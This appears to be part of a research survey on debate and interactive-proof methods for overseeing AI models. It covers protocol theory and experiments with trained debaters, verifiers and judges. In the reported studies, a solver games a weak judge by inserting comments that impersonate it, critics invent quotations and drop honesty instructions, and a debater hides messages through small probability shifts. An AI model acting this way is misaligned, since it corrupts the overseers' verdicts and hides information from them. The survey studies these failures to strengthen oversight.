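Here the critic could show the judge the fast test. A claim in a research report may have no such test, and the judge cannot tell an argument with a hidden flaw from a sound one. The proponent may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning the proponent might not help.

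Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by covering only tasks in which the honest debater can feasibly check every step. Checking every step takes a lot of work when arguments branch. If each claim rests on 99 others and the argument has three levels, the critic has to check 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

### Prover-estimator debate and stability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that the honest side would not have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one probability, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which probability is wrong, so it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance.

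However, the estimator's uncertainty could also defeat an honest prover. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the subclaims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%, even if every subclaim is true. The protocol therefore requires a stable decomposition, in which a few small errors in the subclaims do not change the conclusion.

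The 2025 work calls this condition (ε, ρ)-stability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that it is equivalent to a limit on a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate this quantity, one gives each subclaim i a weight t_i so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this, and the condition is that it does not exceed ρ:

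min Σ_i t_i ≤ ρ, where t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every set B of errors that reverses the conclusion

In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose the prover reports that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. It would have to be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 to reverse the majority. A weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is therefore enough, and the total is 66/17, or just under 4. If the prover reports only 50 supporting papers, a single error reverses the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The prime-number argument has a sensitivity of 10 because its conclusion depends on all ten range claims being true.

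AISI lists several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI also expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before presenting evidence, and a wrong interpretation could invalidate everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone knows the right answer at such points, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

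An argument that looks stable may not be. If 20 of the 66 papers relied on the same faulty dataset, one mistake would reverse the majority. Human biases cause the same problem, because different judges tend to share them.

### An optimal protocol for stable arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Each round has three steps:

1. The proponent breaks the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must imply the claim.
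2. The critic calculates the sensitivity. If it is greater than ρ, the proponent loses immediately.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. If the original claim is false, some set of wrong answers must have caused the error, and that set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The critic therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and the judge catches the proponent with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels of 99 subclaims with ρ = 4, this lower bound is 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false claim, whereas checking everything at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

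The critic can use the same method whatever the proponent does, without identifying which subclaims are false. In prover-estimator debate, the best reply to a dishonest prover can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, which makes that reply harder to train for. The new protocol's guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

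Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if people's judgement remains a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the critic and judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 5%, that is 58 judgements. The count includes judgements that the critic predicts itself, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the critic does most of the checking.

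A better protocol would need more information than answers to questions provide. Classical proofs get that information from the written-out computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgement. Their bound does not cover a critic that can also examine the proponent's activations.

### One prover and a robust computation

Chen, Kalai and Xi asked in July 2026 whether a single prover could be enough. It isn't always enough. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof relativises for all computations. For example, if a computation uses the answers to a million yes-or-no questions to determine whether the number of yeses is odd, one false answer reverses the result. A verifier who repeats 1,000 of the questions has only a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

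The result would be easier to check if it did not depend on a few answers. Let Q be the true record of all ℓ questions and answers when a computation C consults an oracle O on input x. C is ε-robust if

C_{Q′}(x) = C^O(x) for every Q′ that is ε-close to Q

Here C_{Q′}(x) is the result of using the answers in Q′ instead of the oracle's. Q′ is ε-close if someone could produce it by altering at most εℓ entries and letting later questions change in response to the altered answers.

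Their cheapest protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier the root of a Merkle tree that commits it to this record.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation reaches the claimed result if it uses the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
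4. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and rejects if any answer differs.

Storing the answers as data makes a classical proof possible again, because the rest of the computation is then fully written out. The verifier only has to make sure that few of the answers are false.

For a computation that can tolerate 1% of its answers being wrong, the verifier repeats 2/0.01 = 200 randomly chosen questions. If the claimed result is false, more than 1% of the recorded answers must be false, and the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 300 checks, it falls to about 5%. These probabilities are the same whether the computation asked ten thousand questions or a million.

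This protocol is only computationally sound, which means that a prover with enough computing power to break the hash function could cheat. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. When later questions depend on earlier answers, these protocols need more queries, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The verifier's computation also grows with the total number of questions, although the number put to people stays small.

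When the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, another solution needs only one query and does not require robustness. Suppose the oracle squares numbers, and the computation asks for the squares of 2 and 5. The prover commits to a polynomial for the questions, G(z) = 3z − 1, which gives 2 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It also commits to a polynomial for the answers, F(z) = (3z − 1)². The verifier picks a random point, say z = 7, where G is 20 and F is 400, and checks that the oracle also gives 400 as the square of 20. If the prover had falsified either answer, F would be a different polynomial of degree at most 2, which could match the true one at no more than two points. As in sumcheck, a random point from a large enough range would almost certainly expose the false answer.

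Human judgement is undefined at such random points, so this protocol doesn't apply to it directly. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as a possible use, since any database can be converted into a low-degree polynomial. The verifier would still need a trusted source for the polynomial's value at the random point, and that value generally depends on every entry in the database.

Neither kind of protocol covers tasks that people don't know how to do, because the verifier must have a description of the computation, even if running it would take too long. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify such tasks and which realistic tasks are robust.

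### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

These theorems concern models that already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how models could learn this from debates. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to a certain class of judges. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the true answer.

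For some tasks, debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperative critic can choose arguments that help the debaters learn the judge's standards from the verdict, even if those arguments don't help it win. Lechner and colleagues introduce a "debate learning dimension", which gives the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperative debaters can guarantee if they follow a fixed strategy.

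A judge's wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes in learning from debate than wrong labels cause in ordinary learning. For any number d greater than 1, there are tasks on which a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of dk mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 10 and k = 100, the learner makes around 1,000 mistakes. In comparable problems where the learner sees labels that are all correct except for 100, it would make about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues prove this for specially constructed tasks, so the result does not establish how sensitive real debate training is, but it shows that even rare errors by a judge can be harmful.

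### Steering a judge with accurate statements

A debate can also reach the right verdict while misleading the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The rules reward the debater for being right about the bridge's safety but don't restrict what the debater implies about the cause.

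Holland and colleagues analyse how the proponent can send a hidden message in the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgements. At each step, the proponent reports a probability that need only be accurate to within a certain tolerance. It can therefore shift every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the message. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, the shifts change the proponent's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. Over T steps, the information they convey grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the whole message has been sent.

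This particular channel seems slow. For K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps. But a practical debate would probably have a much looser tolerance. With shifts of one percentage point, Δ²T would reach 1 after 10,000 steps.

As a partial remedy, the researchers let the critic challenge the average error over a window of W steps. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but a constant shift does not, so this check can detect shifts about √W times smaller. An honest proponent with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that uses a detectable constant shift wins less than 1% of the time. The check requires more work from the judge and would not stop a debater from selecting true but one-sided evidence about the bridge.

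### Two debaters or a robust computation

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, and that at least one of them must tell the truth. The original proposal for debate acknowledged that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, but with obfuscated arguments, lying is easier.

Part of this objection applies only to some forms of debate. Developers would normally train a model against a copy of itself, which makes the debaters about equally able, although the copies may share the same blind spots. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater only has to be able to carry out the task itself, even if its opponent is more capable. But if the proponent lies, the protocol still relies on an honest critic.

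Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that people make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers changed isn't very meaningful. Li and colleagues defend their limit on sensitivity in nearly the same way, and show that a computation robust to a fraction ε of wrong answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. Both groups therefore rely on similar assumptions about the task.

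For stable arguments, the second debater adds little, because Li and colleagues' critic only calculates weights and picks subclaims at random, which a trusted program could do in principle. The more important difference is that Chen and colleagues' method requires a description of the whole computation in advance, while Li and colleagues' method lets the proponent break down the claim as the debate proceeds. This makes Li and colleagues' method suited to open-ended work such as research, where nobody can write out all the steps beforehand.

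An able opponent matters much more when a single flaw is decisive. Both Chen and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use long contracts to motivate their work, and in a contract one bad clause can be very costly. The claim that all 1,024 clauses are acceptable is not robust, because one changed answer reverses it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. With five reviewers per clause there would be 5,120 answers, but three changed answers about one clause would still reverse the result. The computation would tolerate only two wrong answers, so under the formula 2/ε the verifier would have to repeat all 5,120 questions. An able opponent could instead point to the bad clause, and the judge would have to read only that one.

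Robustness is therefore the more natural assumption for conclusions that weigh many pieces of evidence, while debate suits tasks where one flaw invalidates the conclusion and a critic can find that flaw. Experiments with trained models are needed to measure how often real critics find such flaws. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate steps and the critic has no quick way to find a flaw, Li and colleagues' bound implies that the critic and judge together need at least 900 judgements to be right 95% of the time. AISI hopes a weaker guarantee might be possible in such cases. It expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than strategic ones, and asks whether a protocol could rule out intentional mistakes without requiring the whole argument to be so stable.

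## Experiments with trained provers, debaters and judges

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is a fixed program, so mathematicians can prove that it rejects false claims whatever the prover does. A neural network verifier learns its strategy from examples, so it may reject every false claim in training and still accept one from a prover that argues differently. Proving that good strategies exist also does not guarantee that training will find them.

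### Training a prover to convince a fixed program

One way to keep the original guarantee is to train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer to a hand-written verification program.

Short proofs exist for this task. Suppose the numbers are 210 and 45, and the model answers 15. The verifier can check that 15 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model can give the equation 5 × 45 − 1 × 210 = 15. Any number that divides both 45 and 210 also divides the left-hand side, so it can't be greater than 15. A model that answered 5 could not give a similar equation, because every such combination of 210 and 45 is a multiple of 15.

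Ordinary training taught the model to give correct answers but not to prove them, so the researchers trained it on transcripts in which an honest prover convinces the verifier. They also tried adding either reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when the verifier accepts, or intermediate steps in the transcripts.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | none |
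| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts and reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier's soundness holds for every pair of numbers and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows how the verifier works. The share of answers proved is only an average over the sampled pairs. A user who accepts only proved answers is protected from wrong ones but has to discard some correct ones. After training on plain transcripts, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% of all its answers were wrong, so about 97% of the unproved answers were correct.

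This approach works only where someone can write the verifier. Nobody can write one for good legal advice.

### Training the verifier as well

Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier too. They build on prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, and compare several protocols. The main protocols are listed below, with the class of problems each could solve if both sides played perfectly.

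| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | One message from the prover | NP |
| debate | 2, opposed | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, unable to talk to each other | Many rounds | NEXP |

NP contains problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, and NEXP allows proofs of exponential length. The researchers also cover Merlin-Arthur classifiers and versions in which the verifier learns nothing beyond the answer.

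In nip, training minimises two losses. If W₁ is the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and W₀ its highest error rate on any false claim, then

verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀, prover's loss = W₁ − W₀

The prover therefore gains whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then chooses its best reply, the approximate equilibria of this game correspond to valid interactive proofs.

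The trained networks may not reach such an equilibrium, partly because training normally reduces the average error rate rather than the highest. The researchers describe training methods that match the theory more closely, but did not use the more advanced ones in their experiments.

The first experiment used graphs with about ten points each and a verifier limited so that it could not reliably tell on its own whether two graphs were isomorphic. With nip, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, which it could do by choosing a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. The other protocols brought no improvement. In adp the verifier can't ask questions, and with two provers the strategy is harder to learn. In theory mnip is at least as powerful as nip, so a protocol's theoretical power was a poor guide to what the networks learned.

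The second experiment used Python programs written to plain-language specifications. For each problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and the researchers fine-tuned both for eight rounds on exchanges that ended in the right verdict.

Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11%, came from nip and mnip. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline. The lone verifier rarely accepted a program, so it had few correct acceptances to learn from, and training made it accept programs even less often. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' accuracy changed little.

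To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Mnip did best by this measure, but it misses many serious weaknesses. For example, a verifier that is wrong 70% of the time on some program would fail all ten runs only about 3% of the time. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that training a prover this way partly means training it to mislead.

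### Adding a critic for a weaker judge

Most experiments on debate ask existing models to argue, without further training. Many early debate experiments hid a text from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the judge answered questions about a short story but saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. A debater can help such a judge just by finding the right passage.

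Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. A strong model proposes a solution, a copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

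| Task | Debater / judge | Problems | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 120 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 119 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
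| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 976 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 975 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. But the judge sometimes did worse with consultancy than when it saw only the solution, because a one-sided defence persuaded it to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate only brought the judge back to its performance with the solution alone. The gains are also smaller in plain accuracy, at 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. On code, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the larger Qwen pair's gain in macro-F1 from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

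In an example from an earlier version of the second study, by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped a judge find a bug in a program. The program had to construct a tree with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. It rejected s as impossible only if s was less than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that for n = 3 the sum can't be less than 5, so the program should reject s = 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

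In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

Elasky and colleagues first concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three pairs that benefited on code and logic, at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reviewed from full debates contained such checks, compared with 31% for gpt-oss. In the later study, they suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's claims without scrutinising them. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic may also be harder for the judge, but the drop suggests that a judge can write out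 a check without relying on it.

This matters for soundness, because a judge that follows the critic is only as reliable as the critic. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no incentive to lie, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a dishonest critic. A judge that can check only a few facts may also be misled by a true but irrelevant statement, if confirming it leads the judge to trust whoever made it.

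Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the five rows where debate beat consultancy, showing the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave scores within 0.02 of the full debate. In theory, debate relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute down to one step, but these models either did not need the extra rounds or could not use them effectively.

### Human judges

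People may use debates differently from weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

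Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but stayed about the same with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several judges voted, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but guessing between two statements would score 50%. The percentages for single judges are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate may therefore have corrected mistaken beliefs without making people much more accurate than chance. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value of 1.0 means this result doesn't support that claim.

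Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues ran over 40 experiments with AI judges, so about two would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 even if debate had no effect.

### Training against a judge

A judge that works well on existing models can fail once training rewards a model for convincing it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters that learned from its own verdicts on school mathematics. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's pass rate.

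Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was not updated during training. In the debate version, the first model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

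Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The steady accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack true answers can't tell when to stop training.

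Debate worked this well only under certain conditions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic made up quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of this weakness. Kenton and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

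The theory of debate assumes that an honest debater can persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the critic learned to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Critics also stopped following an instruction to be honest during training. Those told to confirm correct solutions became as adversarial as those told to attack them, because both received the same reward for attacking.

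The choice of reward can undermine training in theory too. Lechner and colleagues prove that a critic that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, because in the worst case it loses every debate whichever strategy it uses. In one of their examples, debaters trained this way make many mistakes, while debaters that minimise regret (their losses compared with the best they could have achieved) make few.

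### Guarantees that survive training

Training the prover does not weaken soundness when the verifier is a fixed program that has been proved sound. This applies to verifiers for the greatest common divisor and for cryptographic proofs of inference, although the soundness of the latter depends on cryptographic assumptions. Completeness has to be tested empirically, because a trained prover may fail to prove answers that have a proof. Such failures make the system less useful but do not expose users to false claims.

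When the verifier or judge is a neural network, soundness becomes an empirical claim as well, and it applies only to the provers tested. If a trained verifier rejects 3,000 random false claims from one prover, the 3/n rule bounds its error rate against that prover at 0.1%. The bound does not carry over to a prover with a different strategy, because the verifier then faces a different distribution of arguments. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's weights stayed fixed, but its verdicts became much less accurate as the solver learned to persuade it.

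A better test is to freeze the verifier and train new provers specifically to deceive it. Any success refutes the claim that the verifier is sound, but repeated failure shows only that those training runs did not find a weakness. A stable contest between two trained models also does not show that they have reached an equilibrium. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, win rates settled after about 40% of training, but the researchers matched each model only against opponents from nearby stages of the same run. A strategy that neither side had discovered could still defeat the judge.

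## Requiring a prover to show features or certificates

A trained verifier can reach correct verdicts without anyone learning why they are correct. Some researchers therefore restrict what the prover may send, so that its message also serves as an explanation. The prover might have to identify the part of an input that determines the answer, or send part of a model along with data that anyone can check.

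### How a prover and a classifier can share a code

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to label each input from a small part of it, such as a patch of pixels, that a prover selects. They call this part a feature, so the word here does not refer to something in a model's activations.

If the only prover is cooperative, it and the classifier can end up using a meaningless code. Suppose the task is to tell images of boats from images of islands. Both kinds of image show sea and sky, so neither feature distinguishes them. But the prover has access to the whole image, so it can send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The classifier can learn this code and classify every image correctly, but anyone who took the patches as an explanation would wrongly conclude that sea distinguishes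 boats from islands.

A second prover, which tries to make the classifier name the wrong class, can break this code. The classifier doesn't know which prover sent a feature, and it may answer "don't know". Wäldchen and colleagues call the classifier Arthur, the helpful prover Merlin and the deceptive one Morgana. In the example, training could go as follows:

1. Morgana sends a patch of sky from a boat image, and Arthur answers "island".
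2. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Merlin's code no longer works, so Merlin starts sending features that only one class has, such as part of the boat.
4. Morgana can't copy this, because it may only send features that are present in the image, and an island image contains no boat.

Arthur has to judge each feature on its own. If it saw both provers' features together, as a judge in a debate would, Merlin and Arthur could still use a code that signals the class through uninformative features. Suppose the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) belong to one class and (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6) to the other. Each number from 2 to 6 appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class. But Merlin can always send the smaller number, and Arthur can choose the pair with the largest sum that fits everything it has seen. For (3, 4), Merlin sends 3, which also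 fits (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, only (3, 4) fits, so Arthur is still correct. If Arthur saw the 4 alone, it would pick (5, 4), which is in the wrong class.

### How well the features determine the class

The guarantee concerns average precision, which is defined using two random inputs. Merlin selects a feature from the first, and the second is drawn from the inputs that contain that feature. The average precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. It is 1 if Merlin's features determine the class, and 0.5 if they carry no information about it and the two classes are equally common.

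Precision is hard to measure directly, because a large feature rarely appears twice in a dataset. Arthur's errors are easier to measure:

- Completeness: in each class, Arthur gives the right answer from Merlin's feature with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: in each class, Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's feature with probability at most ε_s. Answering "don't know" does not count as an error here.

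Small error rates do not guarantee high precision. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 images of six fish and six fruits, split into two classes. The first class has six images that each show a different fish, and one that shows all the fruits. The second has six images that each show a different fruit, and one that shows all the fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two group images, and Morgana can exploit only those two, so both error rates are 1/7. Yet each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the average precision is 0.5.

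The trick works because the fish are spread out in one class and packed into one image in the other. Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this. For a set of features F, a feature z in F and a class l, the researchers compute

κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F) / P(x contains z | x is in class l and contains something from F)

For any one of the fish, this is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. To get κ, they take the worst feature in each input, average over the inputs of class l that contain a feature from F, and choose the F and l that give the largest average.

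Two more quantities are needed. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use. It is 1 if they do equally well. The class imbalance B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The bound is then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Suppose Arthur is right on 95% of Merlin's features, Morgana fools Arthur on 1% of inputs, κ is 6, and α and B are both 1. The average precision is then at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.06/(0.95 + 0.06), or about 0.89. If there are two equally common classes, the class carries one bit of information, and a precision of 0.89 means Merlin's features provide at least half a bit about it on average.

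If Morgana succeeded only a tenth as often as Merlin (α = 0.1), the same error rates would guarantee a precision of only 0.56. Morgana may be weaker even when both provers use the same algorithm. In another example from Wäldchen and colleagues, Merlin shows the few non-zero pixels of an image, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these images has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Morgana would have to solve the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, to find them. She would rarely succeed, even though the pixels carry no information about the class.

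Nobody knows how to calculate κ for most real datasets. It can't exceed the number of features in an input, but that limit is often too high to give a useful guarantee. An image of 28 × 28 pixels contains up to 784 square patches of a given size, and with κ = 784 the example above guarantees a precision of only 0.06. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if a dataset allows a high κ, exploiting it would be computationally hard for Merlin.

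For small tables of data, Morgana can try every option, since a census record with 14 entries has only 3,432 subsets of seven. If Morgana plays perfectly and Arthur plays as well as possible against it, the proven guarantee doesn't involve κ. If something goes wrong on a share ε of inputs, Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set that contains the other 1 − ε. In the fish example, that set is the 12 images with a single fish or fruit.

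### Tests on census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a company could use the system to hide discrimination. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one entry from each census record, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still tell men and women apart. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped this, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so Arthur no longer discriminated.

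Ordinary explanation methods were easier to fool. The researchers retrained a standard classifier against each of six methods that score how much every entry matters. The classifiers still identified a person's sex with over 98% accuracy, but the explanations no longer gave sex much weight.

The guarantee does not rule out informative substitutes. When the records also included family relationship, Merlin used that entry under the heavier penalty, and Arthur reached 71% accuracy. Someone still has to decide whether relying on family relationship is discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a hiring system with their own Morgana, which would need to be about as capable as the company's Merlin.

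For images, they used handwritten digits and asked Arthur to tell 2 from 4 or 6 from 9. Small features recur often enough in this dataset for the researchers to measure precision directly. For example, 13 images shared one feature that Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The bound, which they calculated by assuming moderate κ and α, always stayed below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and far too low when Merlin could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits. These results support the assumption for simple digits but leave it untested on more complex images.

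### Concepts in place of pixels

Pixels make poor messages for larger images, because the provers have too many to choose from and people can't easily interpret the selection. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) had the provers send concepts instead. For photographs, the pretrained model CLIP scored how well each image matched each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each chose 32 of these scores, and Arthur had to name the class from them or decline. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes, another network supplied the concepts.

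The table gives completeness and soundness, here averaged over all images. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of classifier when it was given every concept.

| Images | Provers send pixels | Provers send concepts | All concepts visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% | 77.1% |
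| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% | 81.4% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (synthetic scenes) | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (synthetic scenes) | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% | 97.8% |

Using concepts made the method workable on photographs. The system beat a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but the ResNet-50 did not use CLIP. Based on the fairer comparison in the last column, restricting Arthur to 32 concepts appears to have lowered performance on photographs by about 3 to 10 percentage points.

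High soundness means little without completeness, since a classifier that always answers "don't know" is perfectly sound. But soundness does not come automatically. When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana, completeness stayed high while soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100, 10% on ImageNet and 52% on COCOLogic.

These soundness figures apply only to the Morgana that the researchers trained. They have no estimates of κ or α and did not calculate the precision bound. Precision can't be measured either, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores. The researchers describe the theory as a motivation for their method rather than a certificate.

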